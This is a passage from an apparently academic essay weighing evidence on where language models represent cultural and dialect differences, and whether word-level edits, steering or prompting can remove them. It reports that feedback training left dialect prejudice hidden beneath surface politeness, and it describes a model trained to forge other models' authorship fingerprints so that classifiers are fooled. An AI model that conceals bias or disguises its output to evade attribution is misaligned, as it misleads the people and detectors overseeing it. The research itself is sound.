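The test has a serious weakness, though. The probe had seen only normal text in training, so its response to scrambled text may be arbitrary. Hicke and Mimno's shuffling test with novelists had the same problem. Here it could produce the whole asymmetry, because the probe has only two labels and their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that scrambled text of any kind looks more like Hong Kong style to the probe, perhaps because playful slogans in mixed languages are less regular than standard written Chinese. In this invented example, shuffling adds 5 to the log-odds of "Hong Kong" for both texts:

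| Text | Log-odds of "Hong Kong", before → after | Probability of the correct label, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | +2 → +7 | 0.88 → 0.999 |
| Mainland | −2 → +3 | 0.88 → 0.05 |

A single shift in one direction reproduces both of Wang and colleagues' findings, without any difference in how the model represents the two styles. Training a new probe on shuffled text would be a fairer test. If word order matters only for Mainland style, the new probe should still classify Hong Kong texts correctly but do worse on Mainland ones. Adding a third label for shuffled text would also help, because the probe would not have to assign it to either culture.

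Unequal numbers of examples could also push uncertain cases towards one label. The published totals are 1,976 Hong Kong slogans and 861 Mainland ones, which would favour "Hong Kong". But these totals, about 70% Hong Kong, are hard to reconcile with the test results. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 67.5% of the Hong Kong slogans, 92.0% of the Mainland ones and 81.9% overall, which is possible only if about 41% of the test slogans came from Hong Kong.

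Models could also write in a style that they failed to recognise. Gemma 3 12B identified only 8.3% of the Hong Kong film titles, but when it wrote titles for Hong Kong, an automatic classifier accepted 79.6% of them as Hong Kong titles. The classifier was only about 82% accurate. For slogans, models often just inserted the words "Hong Kong", which identifies the place without imitating its style.

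### Values and the country label

A model can represent a culture's label without representing the rest of the culture, and this is clearest for values. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) studied three small models, including Gemma 3 4B, which the persona study also used. They turned questions from the World Values Survey into dilemmas with two options and measured how likely each model was to choose each option.

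One set of dilemmas contrasts traditional values with secular ones, and the other contrasts an emphasis on security with one on self-expression. The model's position on each axis is the average probability of the secular or self-expressive option over many dilemmas. Dang and colleagues compared these positions with survey results from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

Telling a model that it was a person born and living in one of these countries brought it significantly closer to that country's survey results in only 1 of 12 combinations of model and country. A probe could presumably have identified the country from the hidden states in all 12. Longer prompts that described a typical respondent's values worked more often, though not significantly in Llama 3.2 3B.

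Dang and colleagues also steered the models with the average difference between hidden states for the two options. The effect was strongest at layers 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, at layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen3 4B, and at four layers between 8 and 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Combined with a detailed prompt, steering brought the models significantly closer to the survey results in 22 of 24 tests. This comparison favours steering, because the researchers adjusted its strength for each country to match that country's results as closely as possible.

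Steering one set of values also changed the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$E = \frac{|\Delta d_{\text{unintended}}|}{|\Delta d_{\text{intended}}|},$$

where each $\Delta d$ is a change along one axis. The average was between 0.72 and 0.81, so for every unit a model moved along the intended axis, it moved about three quarters of a unit along the other. The two axes are also correlated in the survey itself, at 0.47 between countries, so models may have learned this link from human writing. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a related difficulty. One fixed vector per country, added at layer 32 of the model Phi-4, suited a target with six separate attributes poorly.

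### Culture neurons in the upper layers

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, searched for individual neurons that respond to one culture. They ran texts from six cultures through four models and measured how often each neuron was active for each culture. After scaling these rates to add up to 1, they calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{6} q_m \ln q_m,$$

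where $q_m$ is the scaled rate for culture $m$. The entropy is 0 if a neuron responds to only one culture and $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, if it responds equally to all six. They called the 1% of neurons with the lowest values culture-specific. They found language-specific neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia articles in six languages.

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons. Both kinds were mostly in the upper layers, although Llama 2 7B had a second group near the bottom. Setting a culture's neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text from that culture and had little effect on text from other cultures. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero had almost no effect.

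It is less clear whether these neurons respond to culture or to language. Each culture in the study is paired with one language, and Wikipedia covers only one register of that language. A neuron that responds to German slang or poetry could therefore count as cultural. Because of the 1% cut-off, a neuron that only just misses the list of language neurons also counts as purely cultural. Language alone can produce a similar pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) broke down the activity of three models into simpler features and found that most language-specific features were in the middle to late layers. Suppressing these features mainly harmed prediction in the corresponding language.

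Namazifard and Galke's texts also mix facts, values, proverbs, dialects and levels of formality, so even if the neurons are cultural, their position can't show where any one of these is represented.

### No single layer for culture

Premise 3 treats the layer where a signal peaks as the place where the model represents the difference. For culture, the estimates are spread over much of the network:

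| Sense | Model | What the researchers measured | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, possibly with style | Gemma 3 4B | highest probe accuracy (Jackson and colleagues) | 0.53 |
| Facts | Gemma 2 9B | culture changes the answer (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 0.55–0.71 |
| Facts | Llama 3.1 8B | description first names the right country (Yu and colleagues) | 0.40–0.68 |
| Facts | 18 models | correct name becomes the top prediction (Chelombitko and colleagues) | 0.88–0.97 |
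| Values | Gemma 3 4B | strongest steering (Dang and colleagues) | 0.35–0.44 |
| Values | Llama 3.2 3B | strongest steering (Dang and colleagues) | 0.29–0.43 |
| Values | Qwen3 4B | strongest steering (Dang and colleagues) | 0.44–0.53 |

Where cultural differences appear depends on the model. Dang and colleagues used the same dilemmas and the same kind of steering throughout, yet the best layers in Llama and Qwen did not overlap in relative depth. The location also depends on whether researchers measure what can be read from the layers or what the model expresses. In the mythology study, probes could often identify a name's culture well before the correct name became the top prediction, although the two tests used different prompts.

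Where cultural differences appear probably also depends on which sense of "culture" is meant, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe read nationality best at layer 18, while steering changed values most at layers 12 to 15. This gap may instead reflect the difference between probing and steering. Settling this would require measuring several senses of culture in one model with the same method.

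We therefore can't assign "the cultural difference" in Premise 3 to a layer without specifying the sense of culture, the model, and whether the information is readable there or used by the model. The argument about interventions concerns a culture's way of writing, which none of these studies traced through the layers separately from facts, values and labels.

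## Whether changing vocabulary reaches the cultural signal

Vocabulary-level interventions enter the model at different points, and some can affect every layer. Premise 4, that such interventions reach only features that peak in early layers, does not account for these differences.

### Where each intervention acts

| Intervention | Where it acts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a prompt | before the first layer | hidden states at every layer, for that text |
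| Swapping words in training data | before the first layer, during training | weights in every layer, for all later texts |
| Editing embeddings | layer 0 | the starting point of every running sum |
| Word lists and altered token probabilities | after the last layer | the next token, and the hidden states of tokens after it |
| Editing the finished text | outside the model | the text only |
| Steering, or removing a direction | chosen layers | hidden states from those layers upwards |
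| Fine-tuning | the weights | potentially everything |

The first five rows count as vocabulary-level if the change affects only words. The last two are the usual alternatives. Steering adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$, which Dang and colleagues write as $h' = h + \alpha v$, and shifts every text by the same amount. Removing $v$ instead makes all texts equal along that direction.

Word lists can target whole constructions as well as individual words. *Antislop* (2025) describes a program that checks a model's output for banned words, phrases and patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". When one appears, the program goes back to the first token of the match, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is between 0 and 1, and picks again. At $s = 0.4$, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.00006 before rescaling. This intervention changes only which tokens the model outputs.

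### The case that changing words is not enough

Replacing every content word can leave the grammar unchanged. The compact education phrase could become "learners' cross-cultural interaction ability growth", which still puts four modifiers before the noun. If the British and Chinese personas differ in how often they stack modifiers like this, swapping synonyms won't remove the difference.

Editing embeddings has also left bias behind. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. The first computes a gender direction $g$ from pairs of gendered words and removes it from the embedding $w$ of each gender-neutral word:

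$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g.$$

After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But when Gonen and Goldberg had a program sort the 500 words originally most biased towards each gender into two clusters, the clusters still matched the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the edit. The second method trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one entry, which users can then drop. With this method, the clusters matched the original bias in 85.6% of cases. Classifiers trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others, with an accuracy of 88.9% for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

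A short calculation shows why so much remains after the first method. For two edited words $u'$ and $w'$,

$$u' \cdot w' = u \cdot w - (u \cdot g)(w \cdot g).$$

If two words each have a gender component of 0.2, removing it lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier can use those neighbours to detect the gender association.

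This is good evidence that removing one direction can leave the rest of a bias in place, but it doesn't support premise 4. These embeddings have no layers above them, so the remaining bias was at the same level as the part removed. Edits to hidden states can also leave some bias in place. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Nguyen and Tan, who erased a set of race-related directions inside two small language models. This reduced bias by about half, but the method generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

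Research on dialect offers a closer parallel to culture. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race (*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*). In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

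A filter on racial terms could not have prevented this, because the tweets could trigger the stereotypes without containing any. A longer word list would help only partly, because it could catch a word like "finna" (about to) but not the absence of "is" or "are". Every dialect feature that Hofmann and colleagues tested triggered the stereotypes, including both of these and the spelling "-in" for "-ing".

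The researchers also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had additional training on human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect indicated it, the average stayed about the same (−1.15 and −1.03). Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training taught models to conceal racism on the surface while leaving it intact at a deeper level. But feedback training adjusts a model's weights, so it isn't a vocabulary-level intervention, and any kind of intervention can miss a bias that it doesn't target.

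Later studies extend the finding. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports significant bias against every dialect tested, on every trait except friendliness. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model compares the dialect and standard versions directly. The cause is less clear. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) asks whether models respond to race, the low prestige of a dialect, or both.

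Rewriting studies provide the most direct evidence that a way of writing can survive new words. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. They then altered the texts and trained new classifiers on each version:

| Version of the text | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
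| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as bold type and lists | 73.1% |

The chatbots remained easy to tell apart after translation replaced nearly all the words, and also after random word order destroyed the grammar. The words alone are therefore nearly enough to identify a chatbot, and so is whatever survives translation, so changing one leaves the other available. What survives translation may be formatting, length, or the points a chatbot makes, rather than syntax.

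Ordinary paraphrasing is also a weak test of what rewriting can do, since the paraphrasing model wasn't trying to hide the source. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite news summaries to look like the work of a different, chosen model. Classifiers that the rewriting model had never queried attributed the rewrites to the chosen model in 70.2% of cases, compared with 39.3% for the best of six earlier methods. Editing only the text can therefore change even traits that survive ordinary paraphrasing.

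### Why words can reach deep layers

In Jackson and colleagues' own study, the difference between the personas began as words in a prompt. If a British clause and its Chinese counterpart differ only in the nationality they name, replacing "Chinese" with "British" makes the two prompts identical. Because Gemma always chose the most probable token, the texts and the hidden states at every layer would also be identical, and no probe could do better than chance. This single substitution would remove the whole nationality signal, including any part that is structural and peaks late, so premise 4 is false as stated.

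The same reasoning applies to any change in the input. With fixed weights, every difference between two texts' activations at layer 30 comes from a difference in their tokens, so a late peak doesn't mean an intervention has to target the late layers.

Defenders of the premise could fairly reply that deleting the nationality also deletes the persona. A teacher who wants an example of Chinese academic writing without the stereotypes needs to keep the label. The premise could then be narrowed to the claim that replacing content words while keeping the label and the grammar leaves the structural signal in place. That may be true, but comparing peaks layer by layer can't establish it.

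In one part of their dialect study, Hofmann and colleagues paired each tweet with a translation into Standard American English. The paired texts had the same meaning, so the models' different judgements must have come from the wording and grammar. Translating the input would avoid the prejudice but erase the writer's dialect.

Editing training text, before it reaches the first layer, has an even wider effect, because it can change a model's whole way of writing. Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy at telling their outputs apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained two copies of a third model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, although they differed only in the text used for training. The two sets of answers differed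 in more than vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't show what swapping single words would do.

A word list acts on the final probabilities, after the last layer, so it doesn't matter whether a signal peaked at layer 10 or layer 30. The list can't change the hidden state that produced a rejected word, but the replacement becomes part of the input for later words. For example, if a filter makes Gemma begin a noun phrase with "the" instead of "students'", the description may well come after the noun.

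Editing finished text can also change what can be inferred about its author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after GPT-3.5 rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often predicted that the authors were older, a large shift of 1.09 standard deviations. The rewriting could change both grammar and vocabulary, but it didn't change the hidden states of any model that had produced the original.

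It's unclear what an intervention would need to correct, since the personas' whole sentences didn't differ significantly in structure. Even if that test missed nothing, a hidden association could affect a different task, such as grading an essay. The dialect studies make this plausible. When GPT-4 was asked about African Americans by name, its top five adjectives were all positive, but its top five for speakers of the dialect were all negative. No comparable effect is known for Gemma's nationality signal.

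### Tests of words against hidden states

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares several of these interventions on the same task. The researchers split tweets in African American English into a beginning and an ending, and translated both into Standard American English. Six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters chose which ending best followed each beginning. After a beginning in African American English, they chose the ending in the same dialect only 30% to 44% of the time.

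| Intervention | Where it acts | Gain in matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | before the first layer | 2–6 points |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | before the first layer | 5–10 points |
| Giving the context more weight in the token probabilities | after the last layer | 3–7 points |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | the weights | 6–12 points |
| Steering | four selected layers | 18–24 points |

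The researchers steered the model using the average difference between hidden states for the two dialects. To choose the layers, they used a form of activation patching, adding noise to the embeddings of dialect features and then restoring the original hidden states one layer at a time. Three native speakers on the research team also compared 200 pairs of generated endings without knowing which were steered. They chose the steered ending as the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of judgements and the unsteered one in 9.8%.

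These results favour working on hidden states, but the instruction prompt was at a disadvantage. It told models to judge only the meaning and ignore dialect-specific wording. A model that followed it would have no reason to prefer the ending in the matching dialect, so the instruction could hardly raise the score much above 50%. The worked examples were a fairer test because they demonstrated choosing the matching dialect.

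The share of matching choices is also sensitive to where the researchers split the tweets. Splitting them at the midpoint raised Phi-4's score from 40.1% to 60.1%, about as much as steering did. The researchers therefore prefer a measure based on log probabilities, in which a higher score means a stronger overall preference for Standard American English. On this measure, the gap between prompting and steering varied widely:

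| Model | No intervention | Worked examples | Steering | Examples' reduction as a share of steering's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 70.8 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 68.9 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 77% |
| Phi-4 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 48.2 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 88.1 | 82.9 | 19% |

Choosing the right layers helped, but other layers also worked. In Phi-4, steering four random layers lowered the score to 52.4, about two thirds of the reduction from steering the selected ones.

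The study also found that clause-level features triggered the strongest preference for Standard American English in all six models. The main example is negative concord, in which two negative words express one negation, as in "I ain't seen nobody". This suggests that grammar matters more than vocabulary, but in this example changing "nobody" to "anybody" also changes the grammar, because it removes the negative concord. The study didn't include a condition that replaced words while keeping the grammar, so it doesn't test the narrower version of premise 4.

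Working inside the model isn't always better. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, had the model Qwen1.5 14B answer questions in the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They multiplied scores for style, preserved meaning and fluency to get an overall score:

| Method | Shakespeare | *Dream of the Red Chamber* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with three examples | 25.9 | 22.7 |
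| Fine-tuning | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Four existing steering methods | 21.1–26.8 | 15.5–23.4 |
| New method | 28.9 | 29.1 |

Three of the four existing steering methods scored below the prompt on both styles. The new method did better by editing only the attention heads, and the directions within them, most closely linked to style, and by adjusting the strength of the edit for each token. Ma and colleagues also found that probes could detect style to some extent at every layer, so the result doesn't depend on style being confined to deep layers.

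Prompts may be especially effective for personas, and a British or Chinese academic is closer to a persona than to a single trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering scored slightly higher than prompting for personality traits (90.8 vs. 87.9) but much lower for typical personas (67.1 vs. 88.7) and public figures (51.4 vs. 89.1).

Prompting has worked less well for cultural values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested two ways of prompting models to answer opinion questions like people from 15 countries. With both methods, the models' answers were further from people's answers, on average, than the answers of people from different countries were from each other. The distance was 6.14 times as large with one method and 1.94 times as large with the other.

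*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* reports that changing the wording of a prompt changed which layer was best to steer for questions about cultural knowledge. Steering had little effect at most layers, and the average gain was under half a percentage point.

### An experiment that changes words and structure separately

A direct test would change words and structure independently in the same texts. Researchers could make four versions of each of the 270 persona texts. To neutralise words, they would replace vocabulary typical of one persona with the same neutral terms in both sets and leave the grammar alone. To neutralise structure, they would keep the content words and give both sets the same grammatical patterns. For example:

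| | Structure kept | Structure neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept | students' intercultural communication skill development | the development of students' skills in intercultural communication |
| Words neutralised | students' academic writing skill development | the development of students' skills in academic writing |

The model would then read each version without its original prompt, so that it couldn't copy the nationality label. Researchers would train a new probe on each version, because a probe trained on the originals might misclassify edited text, as may have happened with the shuffled Hong Kong and Mainland slogans. They would keep all texts from one template in the same fold. Another version with the same number of irrelevant edits would show how much damage editing does by itself.

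Suppose the probes had these invented accuracies, where chance is 0.50:

| | Structure kept | Structure neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Words neutralised | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Neutralising words alone lowers accuracy by $0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$, and neutralising structure alone lowers it by $0.95 - 0.70 = 0.25$. With neutral words, accuracy is still 0.30 above chance, compared with 0.45 at the start, so two thirds of the advantage over chance would remain after a change of vocabulary. Neutralising both leaves almost no advantage, so the two edits together would remove nearly all of the signal in the text.

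The joint effect is $0.95 - 0.52 = 0.43$, slightly more than the sum of the separate effects (0.40). The extra 0.03 could mean that words and structure partly duplicate each other, so that a probe can rely on one when the other is missing. But the result depends on the scale. In log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, the joint effect is 2.86, less than the sum of the separate effects ($1.56 + 2.10 = 3.66$). The extra 0.03 is also too small to measure with 270 texts per version, since its standard error would be about 0.05 if the four scores were independent.

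If accuracy stayed at 0.95 after editing only the words or only the structure, but fell to 0.52 after editing both, then words and structure would each be enough to identify the persona. A researcher who tested only the words would wrongly conclude that they carried no information about nationality.

Researchers could test premise 4 itself by repeating the probing at every layer. If the premise is right, neutralising words should lower accuracy in early layers but not in later ones. If accuracy instead fell from 0.95 to 0.80 at both layer 10 and layer 30, the premise would be wrong, because the change of vocabulary would have reached the deep layers. The conclusion could still be right, since much of the signal would remain.

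Probe scores would not show whether the remaining signal affects what the model does. To test this, researchers could have the model continue or grade each version, and ask readers who don't know the personas to compare the continuations. They could also generate some new texts while banning the persona-typical words, and others while steering against the nationality direction. If the continuations and grades no longer differed between personas once the words were neutral, a probe could still detect the remaining signal (0.80), but the model would not be using it in those tasks. If they still differed, and the difference disappeared only after the structure was neutral too, that would be direct evidence that changing vocabulary alone is not enough.
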